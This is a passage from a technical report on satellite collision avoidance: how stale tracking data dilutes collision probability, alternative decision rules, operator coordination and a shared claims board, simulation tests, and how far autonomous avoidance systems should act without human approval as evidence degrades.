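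Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are calculating different things. For the example with a σ of 1,000 meters, the defenders' assumption implies that about one such conjunction in 23,000 will end in a collision. Balch's argument implies that the threshold will flag none of those collisions. Both can be true, because the operator is right that each conjunction is probably harmless, but its avoidance system gives it no protection.

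Hejduk and Snow describe a way to quantify the lost protection by multiplying the satellite's lifetime collision risk without avoidance by the share of collisions the system misses. If the lifetime risk is 4 in 10,000 and the system misses 10 percent of collisions, the remaining risk is 4 in 100,000. If old data raise the share missed to 50 percent, the remaining risk rises to 20 in 100,000.

The argument from untracked debris is weaker than it first looks. An operator can't do anything about a fragment nobody has seen, but it can order more tracking of a cataloged object. Cataloged objects are also larger and make more debris when they collide. The remaining argument is about how many extra burns a more cautious rule would require.

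A simple threshold is a problem for a policy that acts alone because it has only two outcomes. An analyst who sees a low Pc and a huge covariance can ask for more tracking, but a threshold rule treats that inconclusive result as safe.

### The alternatives and their cost

The most widely used alternative is maximum probability, which Salvatore Alfano proposed in 2005. The software shrinks the covariance step by step, keeping its shape and the predicted miss the same, and takes the highest Pc it finds. In the example with a σ of 1,000 meters, this raises Pc from 0.44 to 1.5 in 10,000, so the satellite moves. The method doesn't flag every event. In one archived NASA case, it raised Pc from 6 in a billion to about 5 in a million, still well below the threshold. In another, it raised Pc from 7 in 10 million to 4.6 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. Satcat, a commercial conjunction service,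 uses this method for events in the dilution region.

The term "maximum" is misleading because new tracking usually changes the predicted miss distance as well as σ. If an update cut the miss distance in the example from 500 meters to 100 and σ to 250 meters, Pc would be 7.4 in 10,000, five times the maximum calculated for the 500-meter miss.

Balch and colleagues propose drawing an uncertainty ellipsoid around each object and maneuvering whenever the ellipsoids overlap. If the ellipsoids extend to four standard deviations and the errors are Gaussian, the rule would miss at most 0.227 percent of collisions, no matter how poor the tracking is.

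Hejduk and Snow counted how often such rules would call for action, using NASA's messages from October 2018 to December 2023. These are the results for a decision one day before closest approach, in events per satellite per year:

| Rule | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Pc above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Additional events under maximum probability | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Three-standard-deviation ellipse touches the combined disc | 78 | 247 |

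Using maximum probability would double the number of maneuvers in the higher band and increase it by somewhat less than half in the lower one. Hejduk and Snow think operators could probably handle the increase. Most of the additional events deserve some attention because a collision would have produced at least 100 fragments larger than 5 centimeters. Few operators could follow the ellipse rule, which would require a maneuver every five days in the higher band.

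Statistical tests on the miss distance take another approach, which Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, developed. The analyst starts by supposing that the objects will collide, then calculates how surprising the predicted miss would be if that were true. In the simplest version the result is

P = exp(−k² / 2)

where k is the number of standard deviations between the predicted position and the nearest edge of the disc. In the example, P is about 15 percent when σ is 250 meters and 89 percent when it is 1,000. More uncertainty always raises P, so there is no dilution. But P is not the chance of a collision. A value of 89 percent means only that the data give almost no reason to rule one out.

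Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, show that Pc is always lower than this kind of value, so operators can't apply the usual Pc threshold to it unchanged. Carpenter and colleagues suggest dismissing a conjunction when P falls below about 1 percent. They tested this on 19,317 real encounters, shifting each one to create an artificial hit and an artificial near miss. P separated the hits from the near misses better than Pc did.

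In the simple version above, P drops below 1 percent only when the disc is more than about three standard deviations away, so a 1 percent cutoff is almost the same as the ellipse rule in the table. Hejduk and Snow left miss-distance tests for a later study, but their ellipse counts suggest that this cutoff would require dozens of maneuvers per satellite per year at 600 to 800 kilometers, and hundreds at lower altitudes.

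Evidence-based methods separate random error from missing knowledge. *An Evidence-Based Machine Learning Approach to Autonomous Collisions Risk Assessment* (Sanchez, Manzi and Vasile, 2020) uses the reliability of each data source to calculate an interval for Pc instead of a single value. It also proposes a system that would use the resulting risk classes to decide on maneuvers by itself. A wide interval would mean that the system's data are insufficient to determine the risk. The abstract doesn't report how many extra maneuvers this would cause.

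A burn based on old data also has to be bigger. To bring Pc in the example down to 3.2 in a million, the satellite has to shift by about 330 meters if σ is 250 meters, and by about 1,850 meters if σ is 1,000 meters. The larger shift takes more than five times as much propellant if the burn happens at the same time.

For this reason, maximum probability seems more useful for deciding when to order tracking than when to maneuver. At one to four additional events per satellite per year, an operator could request new observations for each one. If the new data show a real threat, the satellite can then maneuver.

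### When the covariance does not grow

None of these methods helps much when the covariance is small but the object isn't where the estimate puts it. In late 2025, for example, another operator's satellite maneuvered about five hours before its closest approach to a Starlink satellite, cutting the predicted miss distance from 9,000 meters to about 60. SpaceX had put the collision probability at zero until the maneuver, and said the other operator wasn't sharing its ephemeris.

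The burn need not have been large. By the rule of thumb for avoidance burns, changing a satellite's speed by about 17 centimeters per second moves it 9 kilometers along its track in five hours. No realistic covariance for tracking errors would have allowed for a shift that large, and scaling the covariance up or down by a modest factor would still have left Pc near zero.

Only new observations could reveal the change. SpaceX's Stargaze system detected the maneuver and sent out new conjunction messages, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the detection. If both operators had relied on screenings every eight hours, there would have been about a 3 in 8 chance that none started in the remaining five hours, even if a radar had already detected the maneuver.

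SpaceX says the avoidance might have failed if observations had been less frequent, screening had taken longer, or the response had needed human approval. The case supports the first two claims better than the third. Hours remained after the detection, so an analyst on duty could probably have approved one burn. Approval would have been an obstacle if the warning had come half an hour ahead, or if hundreds of other conjunctions had needed approval at the same time.

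Solar storms can make estimates stale for every object in low orbit at once. Mashiku and colleagues describe three satellites during one period of solar activity. The first had a high-risk conjunction predicted for day five, which was dismissed on day four after a new orbit calculation. After the storm, a conjunction with the same object reappeared on day six and eventually resolved without a maneuver. The second satellite's conjunction disappeared from the predictions, then returned a day before it was due. The third satellite had only a few hours' notice of a conjunction, although its one earlier conjunction had resolved. An all-clear issued before a storm therefore can't be relied on afterward.

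The geomagnetic storm of May 10 to 12, 2024, was the largest in over 20 years. Atmospheric models predict drag using ap, an index of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. Parker and Linares compared official ap forecasts with the values measured during the storm, which peaked at 400. When the storm arrived, even forecasts less than a day old were too low by 100 to 300. Once the storm had mostly passed, the newest forecast was far too high. In one model, air density at 400 kilometers rose to as much as six times its value 12 hours earlier.

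The Russian satellite began sinking by 180 meters a day instead of 38. A prediction that assumed the old rate would have been wrong by about 10 kilometers along the track after one day. New summaries of its orbit also came less often while it was sinking fastest. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) concludes that the disturbances very likely hastened the reentry of the 12 satellites it studied.

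About 300 satellites were maneuvering in the quiet period before the storm. Afterwards, thousands maneuvered to regain altitude. They made up nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit, and most were Starlink satellites correcting their height automatically. Operators could not have announced these burns more than a few hours ahead, because nobody had forecast the storm properly. Parker and Linares conclude that identifying conjunctions was very difficult or impossible during the storm and for days afterwards.

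Both automation and weather contributed to this problem. Each satellite had a good reason to return to its assigned height, but together they made the existing predictions for thousands of objects obsolete. Parker and Linares found no comparable surge in maneuvers during the storm of October 2003, when few satellites could make such corrections.

### What the policy should do as data age

The time of the latest message can be misleading because a new message may contain an old orbit, so a policy needs to account for when a sensor last observed the object. The standard conjunction data message has fields for the time of the last observation, which the software can check. The software should also have the expected time of the next update, so that it can detect when none arrives.

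The following illustrative limits would be a reasonable starting point for the research satellite and the rocket fragment at about 600 kilometers. An operator would have to set its own limits from past prediction errors.

| Time since the last observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Under 12 hours | Apply the usual Pc threshold |
| 12 to 24 hours | Also calculate maximum probability; if it exceeds the threshold, order tracking and keep the conjunction open |
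| 24 to 48 hours | Stop treating a low Pc as an all-clear; prepare and screen a burn sized for the larger uncertainty, and alert an operator |
| Over 48 hours | Record "no conclusion" and hand the decision over before the commitment point |
| Any age, after an unforecast storm or a known but unmeasured maneuver | Discard earlier all-clears and wait for a new orbit; hand over if none will arrive in time |

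At 400 kilometers the age limits should be much shorter, because drag is stronger. They should also be shorter for a satellite that can maneuver, since its path can change within minutes. For data of any age, the policy should check whether σ exceeds R/√(2T), because above that value the computed collision probability can never reach the threshold. If the uncertainties differ in the two directions, the square root of their product is a reasonable substitute for σ.

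If nobody has taken over by the commitment point, the system still needs a default. NASA's reasoning favors not maneuvering when the data can't show that a burn would help. That reasoning doesn't apply to a prepared burn that lowers the risk across the whole range of plausible positions, but whether the system may still perform that burn on its own depends on how its permission narrows as the data age.

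### Tests with late, frozen and missing updates

Engineers can reuse the simulator from the tests with false data, since it already keeps the correct orbits separate from the messages the policy receives. In these tests, they leave the messages accurate and change only their timing.

| Fault | How to inject it | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back every message by 8, 16 or 24 hours, while σ grows from 250 to 1,000 m | Order tracking, then decide or hand over in time | The policy closes the conjunction because Pc fell from 1.1 to 0.44 in 10,000 |
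| Freeze | From 48 hours ahead, resend one old message every 8 hours with a new creation time | Notice that the time of the last observation hasn't changed | The policy counts the copies as confirmation |
| Drop | Stop all messages about one object 36 hours ahead | Keep the conjunction open and hand over before the commitment point | The object disappears from the list of threats |
| Unannounced maneuver | Five hours ahead, cut the true miss from 9,000 to 60 m; deliver the update after 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours or never | Make a screened burn if the update leaves enough time | The policy waits for its next scheduled check although it could have acted |
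| Storm | Multiply air density by six for two days, with no forecast | Discard earlier all-clears and share new ephemerides before and after height corrections | The policy relies on orbits from before the storm |

If the update about an unannounced maneuver never arrives, no policy can pass the test by skill, because its data have not changed. Engineers should still run this version of the test and count the remaining risk against the whole system, including its sensors and its agreements with other operators.

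Each test with delayed data should be paired with a run of the same conjunction using fresh data. The difference in true collision probability at closest approach shows how much protection the policy lost to the delay, and the difference in propellant use shows how much extra it burned out of caution. The test set should also include harmless conjunctions with late data. Without them, a policy that maneuvers whenever a message is late would score well.

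The engineers should also include simulated direct hits at each data age and count how many the policy acts on. With a combined radius of 10 meters, the formula predicts that a plain threshold of 1 in 10,000 will miss 12.5 percent of them when σ is 250 meters and all of them when σ is 1,000 meters. A policy that handles old data properly should do much better, by ordering tracking or handing over the decision in time. If it does no better at a given age, the avoidance system can't be relied on to protect the satellite with data that old.

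## Lost coordination channels: when two satellites may both move

The collision probability (Pc) in a conjunction data message (CDM) assumes that both objects will follow the paths in the message. So if the other object is a working satellite that may also maneuver, a forecast that accounts for only one satellite's new path is incomplete.

Suppose satellite A will pass 100 meters above satellite B. A's operator plans to raise it 200 meters, which would widen the gap to 300 meters. B's operator can't lower B because a piece of debris will pass just below it, so the operator plans to raise B 300 meters, which would leave it 200 meters above A. Either burn alone would increase the separation. If both satellites burn, they both end up 300 meters above B's original path, and the separation is zero.

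The table also gives Pc for each outcome, calculated with the combined radius of 10 meters and the standard deviations of 500 and 100 meters from the rocket-fragment example. The shorter axis is vertical, and the miss distance along the longer axis is zero.

| | B stays | B climbs 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 100 m apart, Pc 6.1 in 10,000 | 200 m apart, Pc 1.4 in 10,000 |
| A climbs 200 m | 300 m apart, Pc 0.1 in 10,000 | 0 m apart, Pc 10 in 10,000 |

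A's operator, assuming that B will stay, calculates that the burn lowers Pc to 0.1 in 10,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that B will climb, the true Pc after the burn is 1.1 in 10,000, still above the usual threshold. If that chance is more than about 41 percent, A is safer staying where it is. A's operator cannot learn what B's operator is about to decide from tracking data, however good the data are.

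The opposite mistake is also possible. Each operator may expect the other to move, so neither does, and Pc stays at 6.1 in 10,000.

A convention that the higher satellite climbs and the lower one descends would avoid some of these conflicts, but B can't descend here. The operators may also disagree about which satellite is higher. With a standard deviation of 100 meters, there is a 16 percent chance that B is above A. If each operator believes its own satellite is higher and both climb 200 meters, they use propellant without changing the gap.

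Operators therefore need a coordination channel, meaning any link for sharing trajectories and agreeing who will move. Currently they usually coordinate by phone and email, and NASA says a maneuver can take several days to plan and implement as a result. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* (Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues) reports that there are no broadly agreed rules for responding to a predicted collision. Hejduk and colleagues say that operators don't have to register their contact details with the organization that screens for conjunctions.

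### The missed messages about Aeolus

On September 2, 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. By ESA's account, it contacted SpaceX on August 28, and SpaceX answered within a day that it had no plan to act. Pc passed 1 in 10,000 the following evening. ESA prepared a burn that would raise Aeolus by 350 meters and sent the commands on September 1, when Pc was about 1 in 1,000. Aeolus fired its thrusters half an orbit before closest approach.

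SpaceX said that Pc was about 1 in 50,000 when it and ESA last exchanged emails on August 28, and that both had judged a maneuver unnecessary. Pc later rose to about 1.7 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing messages about the increase. SpaceX said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

The two accounts are consistent. SpaceX's answer was reasonable at the time, but it became outdated as Pc rose, and the paging fault prevented a new one. ESA then had to choose a burn without knowing whether SpaceX's silence meant that the Starlink satellite would not maneuver. It didn't maneuver, so the burn worked. If SpaceX had seen the warning but its reply had been lost, both satellites might have moved.

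### Agreements made in advance

Operators whose satellites often pass close to each other can agree in advance which one will move. Under an agreement that Hejduk and colleagues describe, SpaceX does all the avoidance maneuvers for conjunctions between Starlink and NASA satellites. NASA shares its planned maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them, which leaves time for the ordinary screening to finish. The arrangement has worked well, but it leaves SpaceX with every avoidance burn and means NASA can't maneuver at short notice.

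SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time when another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits on its way elsewhere. The other operator is responsible for avoidance well before closest approach, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. SpaceX calls this "time-domain deconfliction" in its July 2026 filing. If the other operator does nothing, or reduces the risk only partly, the Starlink satellite can still move.

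This arrangement needs no message about each conjunction, so a broken phone line or an unread email does little harm. But the first operator has to stop maneuvering early enough for news of its last maneuver to reach SpaceX before the changeover. Suppose SpaceX takes over 24 hours before closest approach (the filing doesn't give the hours), and the other satellite burns an hour before the changeover. If the new trajectory just misses a screening run and takes 16 hours to get through, SpaceX won't know about the burn until 9 hours before closest approach. In the meantime, the Starlink satellite might move into the other satellite's new path.

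SpaceX reports that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to the end of May 2026. Outside the agreements that divide responsibility by time, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. Many operators give no consistent contact details, and Chinese and Russian operators often share neither contacts nor trajectories. When SpaceX can't reach the other operator in a high-risk conjunction, it moves its own satellite. This rule is sensible, but if two operators lost contact and each followed it, both satellites would move.

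The same filing lists 22 events in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce its risk as far as intended. Three happened because Space-Track.org, the website through which the US military exchanges trajectories and CDMs with operators, was temporarily down. The CDMs therefore reached SpaceX too late for the satellites to maneuver. Five others involved newly launched satellites that had entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening or trajectory data, and one involved a maneuvering Russian satellite whose operator had provided no ephemeris. Most of the rest came from inconsistent radar tracking.

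Twenty-two events are few compared with the number of maneuvers Starlink made in those six months, and some may have carried very little risk because SpaceX's threshold is so low. The filing doesn't include a Pc for any of them, or whether the other objects in the three outage events could maneuver. The three outages show that a failure on the ground can prevent a burn even when the satellite and its software are working properly.

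### A shared board for claiming responsibility

Agreements like these fail when both satellites belong to highly automated constellations. A Starlink satellite often fires its thrusters before the next military screening run could include its plan. If the other constellation acts equally fast, neither operator can learn the other's plans in time. Making one operator responsible for avoidance doesn't solve this, because the other may be planning a routine burn for the same few hours.

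NASA had to deal with this problem because its Starling satellites also maneuver automatically. Starling's shared launch was originally going to place it at 550 kilometers, among the Starlink satellites. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but the two constellations still had conjunctions. In 2021, NASA and SpaceX began designing a shared system to handle these conjunctions, which Hejduk and colleagues described in their 2023 paper.

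A central computer on the ground stores the current planned trajectory of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new trajectory, the computer compares it with all the others and returns the results in less than a minute. Speed matters most for satellites without a continuous link. Newman and Hejduk explain that these satellites may have to send down their plans, have them screened and receive the results during a single pass over a ground station.

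The operator attaches one of three labels to each trajectory:

| Label | Meaning | Who receives the CDMs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator is only exploring this option | The operator that submitted it |
| Candidate-definitive | The operator will follow this trajectory if no conjunction exceeds a risk limit that it has chosen | Both operators in each conjunction if the trajectory passes; only the submitter if it fails |
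| Definitive | The operator intends to follow this trajectory whatever the screening finds | Both operators in each conjunction |

With the second label, an operator can also submit several trajectories in order of preference, and the computer adopts the first one that passes. This suits an operator whose communications are too slow for many exchanges.

A conjunction that exceeds either operator's threshold goes on a shared board, where its status starts as "none", meaning neither operator has taken a position. An operator that decides to handle the conjunction changes the status to "claimed" and must soon submit a trajectory that resolves it without creating a new high-risk conjunction. The other operator should then avoid changing its trajectory until after closest approach. An operator can also choose "refused", perhaps because its satellite has no thrusters or has a fault, the warning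 came too late, or Pc is below its own threshold.

Satellite A's operator could submit the 200-meter climb as a candidate and learn within a minute that it would lead to a 300-meter miss and no new conjunctions. The operator would then claim the conjunction and resubmit the climb as definitive. The board grays out the entry but keeps it visible, and marks it for action again if a solar storm or another natural disturbance raises the risk. Satellite B's operator would see the claim and cancel its own climb.

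Newman and Hejduk argue that an explicit claim is safer than a standing rule about who moves. Under a standing rule, B's operator would wait for A to move without knowing whether A's operator had received the warning. With explicit claims, B's operator can see on the board that the status is still "none", meaning nobody has taken responsibility. It can then claim the conjunction itself and complain later.

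### Why no central authority assigns the maneuver

The designers originally expected the central computer to accept only trajectories that passed the screening. Any operator whose trajectory failed would have to find another, so the database would never contain a dangerous conjunction.

They found that the database couldn't be kept free of conjunctions, because a satellite without thrusters will drift into them regardless of which updates the computer accepts. During a solar storm, even routine updates with no planned burn would often fail, and whichever operator happened to submit the next update would have to move its satellite.

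The scheme would also penalize operators for sharing fresh data. Suppose A's operator updates its trajectory three times a day and B's only once. A's operator is more likely to submit the update that reveals the conflict, so A would do most of the maneuvering. B's operator could avoid burns by updating less often. Requiring everyone to update on a schedule wouldn't help much, because the order in which files arrived would still determine which satellite moved.

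A more elaborate computer could weigh the geometry and each operator's priorities, then order the better-placed satellite to move. Operators would have to reveal internal and perhaps proprietary details and accept the computer's decisions. Hejduk and colleagues doubt this is achievable even among operators under one government's service, and they rule it out internationally. The computer could not force an unwilling operator to comply. Its rules would also have to cover every private agreement between operators, including temporary ones that may change daily while a large group of satellites climbs through another constellation.

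The board instead leaves the choice to the operators and records what they did. Licensing authorities can check the record later and act against operators that break their own country's rules. Hejduk and colleagues admit that this seems "underwhelming" at first, and they acknowledge a weakness. If A must decide 24 hours ahead and B can wait until 12 hours ahead, B's operator can leave the status at "none" until A has to move. A then makes all the maneuvers, including some for risks that would have disappeared by the time B had to decide. An audit could reveal the pattern, but only after A had used the propellant.

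### When the link fails after a claim

Hejduk and colleagues expect the status to change to "refused" if an operator's ground station fails, so that the other operator can step in. But someone has to make that change, and an operator that has just lost its link may be unable to. Neither paper describes a time limit after which a claim lapses.

Suppose A's operator claims the conjunction 20 hours ahead and then loses contact with the board. B's operator sees "claimed" but no new trajectory, which could mean that A never planned a burn or that it burned and the new trajectory never arrived. If B stays, the satellites pass 100 meters apart without a burn by A and 300 meters apart with one. If B climbs 300 meters, they pass 200 meters apart without A's burn but meet at the same height with it.

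Sending more confirmations can't remove this uncertainty completely, which computer scientists call the two generals' problem. If some exchange of messages guaranteed that both operators would always act on the same plan, even when messages could get lost, there would be a shortest such exchange. Its last message might not arrive, so the operators would have to act on the same plan without it. But then the exchange would still work with that message removed, so it wasn't the shortest, and no such exchange can exist.

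Operators can still make the uncertainty less dangerous. A claim could expire after two hours unless a new trajectory appears, after which B is free to move and A must not burn. For this to work, A must wait for confirmation that the board has accepted the trajectory, rather than carry out a stored burn merely because nobody has canceled it. If that confirmation gets lost, A stays on its original path while B's operator expects it to move. The satellites then pass 100 meters apart, which is better than a separation of zero, and later tracking can show B's operator that A never moved.

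B's operator could also look for a burn that is safe whether A stayed or climbed. Debris below prevents B from descending 200 meters, which would have taken it 300 meters below A if A had stayed, or 500 meters below if A had climbed. B could instead climb 700 meters, to pass 600 or 400 meters above A. That takes more than twice the propellant of the original plan but doesn't depend on knowing what A did.

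### What Starling and Starlink tested

The experiment with the shared board, called Starling 1.5, was an extension of the Starling mission. NASA originally intended to adapt software it had built for keeping drones apart, but SpaceX built the screening service instead. The experiment was due to start in January 2024 but slipped to May, mainly because one of the four satellites kept needing to reboot.

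The experimenters planned to use conjunctions well below the usual action threshold, so that a mistake would probably be harmless. People would monitor the system, could shut it off, and would handle any serious conjunction by hand, outside the experiment. NASA's conjunction analysts also watched every conjunction separately in case the new process failed.

SpaceNews reported before the test that the satellites would request approval from the ground systems before maneuvering. In the published design, the screening computer, not a person, gives that approval, so the burn still counts as independent execution.

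NASA describes one case in its account of the results, in which Starling accepted responsibility through the screening service, then planned and carried out a maneuver on its own that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* refers to "maneuvers" but gives no number. Hunter (2025) lists the avoidance maneuver among the project's objectives in the December 2025 slides *NASA Small Spacecraft & Distributed Systems* and says operations are complete, but also gives no number.

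The documented maneuver shows that two operators' systems can complete the whole sequence from claim to burn in orbit. It provides very little evidence of reliability, because one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 claims fail, at the same confidence level, would take about 300 successes without a failure. NASA's account also doesn't mention a lost link, an abandoned claim or two operators claiming the same conjunction, which are the situations that would test the protocol hardest.

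SpaceX has opened its screening platform to other operators. The platform will be tested more as more operators use it, but they will all depend on one company's service, and an outage could affect every pair of operators that relies on it.

### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

A second channel can protect against an outage, but only if operators know which one to follow when the two disagree. This became clear in aviation on July 1, 2002, when a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes.

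Both planes carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The units on two aircraft exchange radio messages so that their instructions are complementary. They worked as intended that night, instructing the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But a few seconds earlier, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the danger late, had told the passenger crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed TCAS, and both planes descended.

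The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised. Maintenance work had also disrupted his center's telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who had seen the danger on their own screens couldn't reach him. After the accident, international rules made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

The same conflict can happen without any equipment failing. A standing agreement may require satellite A to maneuver in a conjunction that satellite B's operator has just claimed on the board. If A's software follows the agreement and B's follows the board, both satellites will maneuver. The operators have to decide in advance whether the agreement or the board takes precedence and program that rule into both satellites, because asking each other at the time won't work if the link is down.

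Satellite operators often have hours to respond, while the pilots at Überlingen had less than a minute to resolve the contradiction. Those hours may be enough to detect that the other satellite has moved and plan another burn.

### Planning around gaps in communication

Many satellites are out of contact for much of each orbit even when nothing is broken. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints*, the July 2026 study that tested its policies in a closed-loop simulator, examines how much performance two satellites lose if their operators can share information only after passes over ground stations.

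The researchers simulated 52 conjunctions between pairs of satellites with different operators, with initial miss distances of 1 to 10 kilometers. Each simulation covered the 24 hours before closest approach. At least every two hours, each satellite could wait, speed up by half a meter per second, or slow down by the same amount. The effects of two burns could add up or cancel out.

The score heavily penalized a miss distance of less than 1 kilometer. This penalty faded to zero at 5 kilometers, and there was a much milder one if the satellites ended up too far apart along their orbits. Each burn had a small penalty, so a near-collision was penalized as much as 5,000 burns. The best policies therefore aimed for a miss of about 5 kilometers, and the researchers defined a target range of 4 to 7 kilometers.

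They calculated policies for three levels of communication: the satellites shared information at every decision, only after both had passed over one of six ground stations, or not at all after the initial warning.

| Information shared | Average number of exchanges | Average final miss | Runs ending in the target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every decision | 27.2 | 6.95 km | 60% |
| After ground contacts | 19.4 | 6.95 km | 61% |
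| Never | 0 | 7.94 km | 28% |

Limiting communication to ground contacts reduced exchanges by 28.5 percent with no measurable loss in performance. With no communication at all, the satellites often moved farther than necessary, but none of the simulated passes came within 1 kilometer. When each satellite independently applied rules of thumb, only 17 to 25 percent of runs fell in the target range, mostly because the satellites again moved too far.

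The researchers calculated the two satellites' policies together before the simulation began, so even the pair that never communicated was carrying out two halves of a common plan, as operators with a detailed agreement would. The simulation therefore doesn't show that satellites can manage safely without communicating. Operators who lose contact before agreeing on anything are in a worse position.

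The links in the study also never failed unexpectedly. Each policy included the full schedule of contacts, and information arrived without delay. The burns were also large, since by the rule of thumb for avoidance burns, half a meter per second moves a satellite about 11 kilometers along its orbit in two hours, far more than the few hundred meters that separate A and B.

In two of the conjunctions, the researchers removed contacts one at a time to see which ones mattered. They could drop many of the early contacts with no loss, but had to keep those close to the burns. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but the result makes sense because information about a burn is most useful while there is still time to change it. A test with an outage that ends long before any planned burn may therefore be too easy.

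### Tests with broken links

To test for lost coordination, the simulator has to run both satellites' policies and a separate link in each direction between each operator and the shared board. Engineers usually won't have the other operator's software, so they need several stand-ins for it. For example, one never moves, another moves at a Pc of 1 in 10,000, a third moves at 3 in 10 million, and a fourth makes a routine burn without checking the board.

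In the tests below, satellite A starts 100 meters above satellite B. Either satellite can burn until six hours before closest approach. Each claim lapses after two hours without a new trajectory, and A needs confirmation before it burns.

| Fault | How to inject it | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Cut all links with B from 24 hours ahead; B climbs 300 m in half the runs and stays in the others | A makes a burn that is safe in both cases, or hands over in time | A climbs 200 m on the assumption that B will stay |
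| One-way loss, replies missing | The board receives A's claim and trajectory, but A receives nothing back | A stays; B's operator learns from tracking that A has not moved, and B burns | Both burn, or neither does |
| One-way loss, claims missing | A receives messages but can't send any; B claims the conjunction | A sees B's claim and stays; B burns | A burns on a claim that never reached the board |
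| Late acknowledgment | Delay the confirmation of A's trajectory by three hours; meanwhile A withdraws its claim and B claims | A discards the old confirmation and stays | A burns when the confirmation arrives, and so does B |
| Claimed maneuver never happens | The board accepts A's trajectory, but A's thruster doesn't fire | B's operator reopens the conjunction and B burns by six hours ahead | The conjunction stays closed although A is on its old path |

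In the first test, A could climb 600 meters instead of 200. The satellites would then pass 700 meters apart if B stayed and 400 meters apart if B climbed. The higher climb takes three times the propellant, so engineers should also run the test with a working link to check that A makes the smaller burn when it has received B's plan.

The last test determines how early a claimed burn must happen. If tracking and screening take up to eight hours to show that A hasn't moved, and B must burn at least six hours before closest approach, A must burn at least 14 hours before closest approach. If detection takes one hour, A can burn as late as seven hours before. If an operator claims a conjunction but plans to burn later than that, the other satellite won't have time to maneuver if the burn fails.

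Engineers should start the outages at different times, mostly around the planned burn. They should also restore the link partway through some runs, so that both satellites receive several hours of old messages at once. A policy that handled the silence correctly may still fail when these messages arrive if it treats an expired claim as new.

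## When a system may act alone, and when that permission should narrow

A system can still calculate a burn when contact with the other satellite's operator is lost or its data are two days old. Someone has to decide beforehand whether it may carry out that burn without human approval. An operator could permanently grant or refuse permission when the satellite enters service, or make permission depend on how good the system's information is at the time.

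### Evidence, decision and authority

Burak Oktenli argued in September 2026 that a system's permission to act alone should change with the evidence. He is an independent researcher completing a master's degree in applied intelligence at Georgetown University, according to his author biography. His essay proposes this approach but does not describe a tested system.

He divides collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer predicts the objects' positions and estimates the uncertainty in those predictions. The decision layer compares the possible responses by their timing, how much they would disrupt the mission, and the risk that would remain after each. The authority layer sets which classes of maneuver the system may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can veto, widen or end that permission.

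All three can run on the same computer, but they should be separate so that a change to one doesn't silently change another. Suppose an operator becomes more worried about collisions and lowers its threshold for the collision probability (Pc) from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the system burns whenever Pc crosses the threshold, the new setting also lets it make many more burns on its own, which nobody may have meant to allow. With a separate authority layer, the operator might have approved at most two unsupervised burns a month. Any further burns would then go to a person until someone deliberately raised the limit.

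Oktenli's main principle, which he calls authority contraction, is that the machine's authority should shrink when the data get old, covariances get worse, models give conflicting results, coordination channels fail, or nobody is sure whether the other object can maneuver. The system may still monitor the conjunction, request observations and prepare options, but it may carry out "only the safest response already authorized for degraded evidence". It must not gain wider discretion because time is running out.

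One argument for this is that operators approve independent execution based on tests, which cover a limited range of conditions. If a policy passed with data less than a day old, that result is little evidence of how it will behave with data three days old. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, likewise argues that an organization should have to show that a system's permissions are still justified, and shouldn't leave them in force merely because it can't prove that anything is wrong.

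Oktenli also worries that if thousands of spacecraft follow rigid thresholds, one fleet's burns can invalidate another's forecasts and prompt more burns. He doesn't think such a cascade is inevitable, but narrowing a system's permission to act alone when forecasts become unreliable would slow one down.

### Waiting is also an action

Taking away a satellite's permission to burn leaves it on its predicted path, with its collision risk unchanged. In the example of the research satellite and the rocket fragment, the collision probability is 3.7 in 10,000, and a prepared burn would cut it to about 3.2 in a million. If the system loses its permission an hour before the commitment point and nobody is on duty, the satellite goes through the conjunction with more than 100 times the risk it would have had after the burn.

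A rule that withdraws permission to act alone when data are poor is likely to do so at a bad time. A solar storm makes data stale throughout low orbit and gives analysts much more work, so the rule would withdraw permission from the whole fleet when operators are least able to take over.

SpaceX has accepted this objection in practice, at least for lost coordination. Its satellites maneuver in response to an alert without waiting to coordinate with the other object's operator, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026).

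But burning on bad data can also be the more dangerous choice. In the earlier example of a misleading alert, a message puts the fragment 100 meters below the satellite's path, and the policy climbs 300 meters. If the message is right, Pc falls from 3.7 in 10,000 to almost nothing. If the fragment is really 300 meters above the path, the climb raises Pc from 7 in a million to 6 in 10,000. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and p is the chance that the message is right. The climb lowers the expected risk only if

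p × 3.7 > (1 − p) × 6.0

which means p has to be above about 62 percent. With a message that is 90 percent likely to be right, the satellite should climb, and standing down would be a mistake. At 50 percent, it is safer not to climb.

### A safest response for degraded evidence

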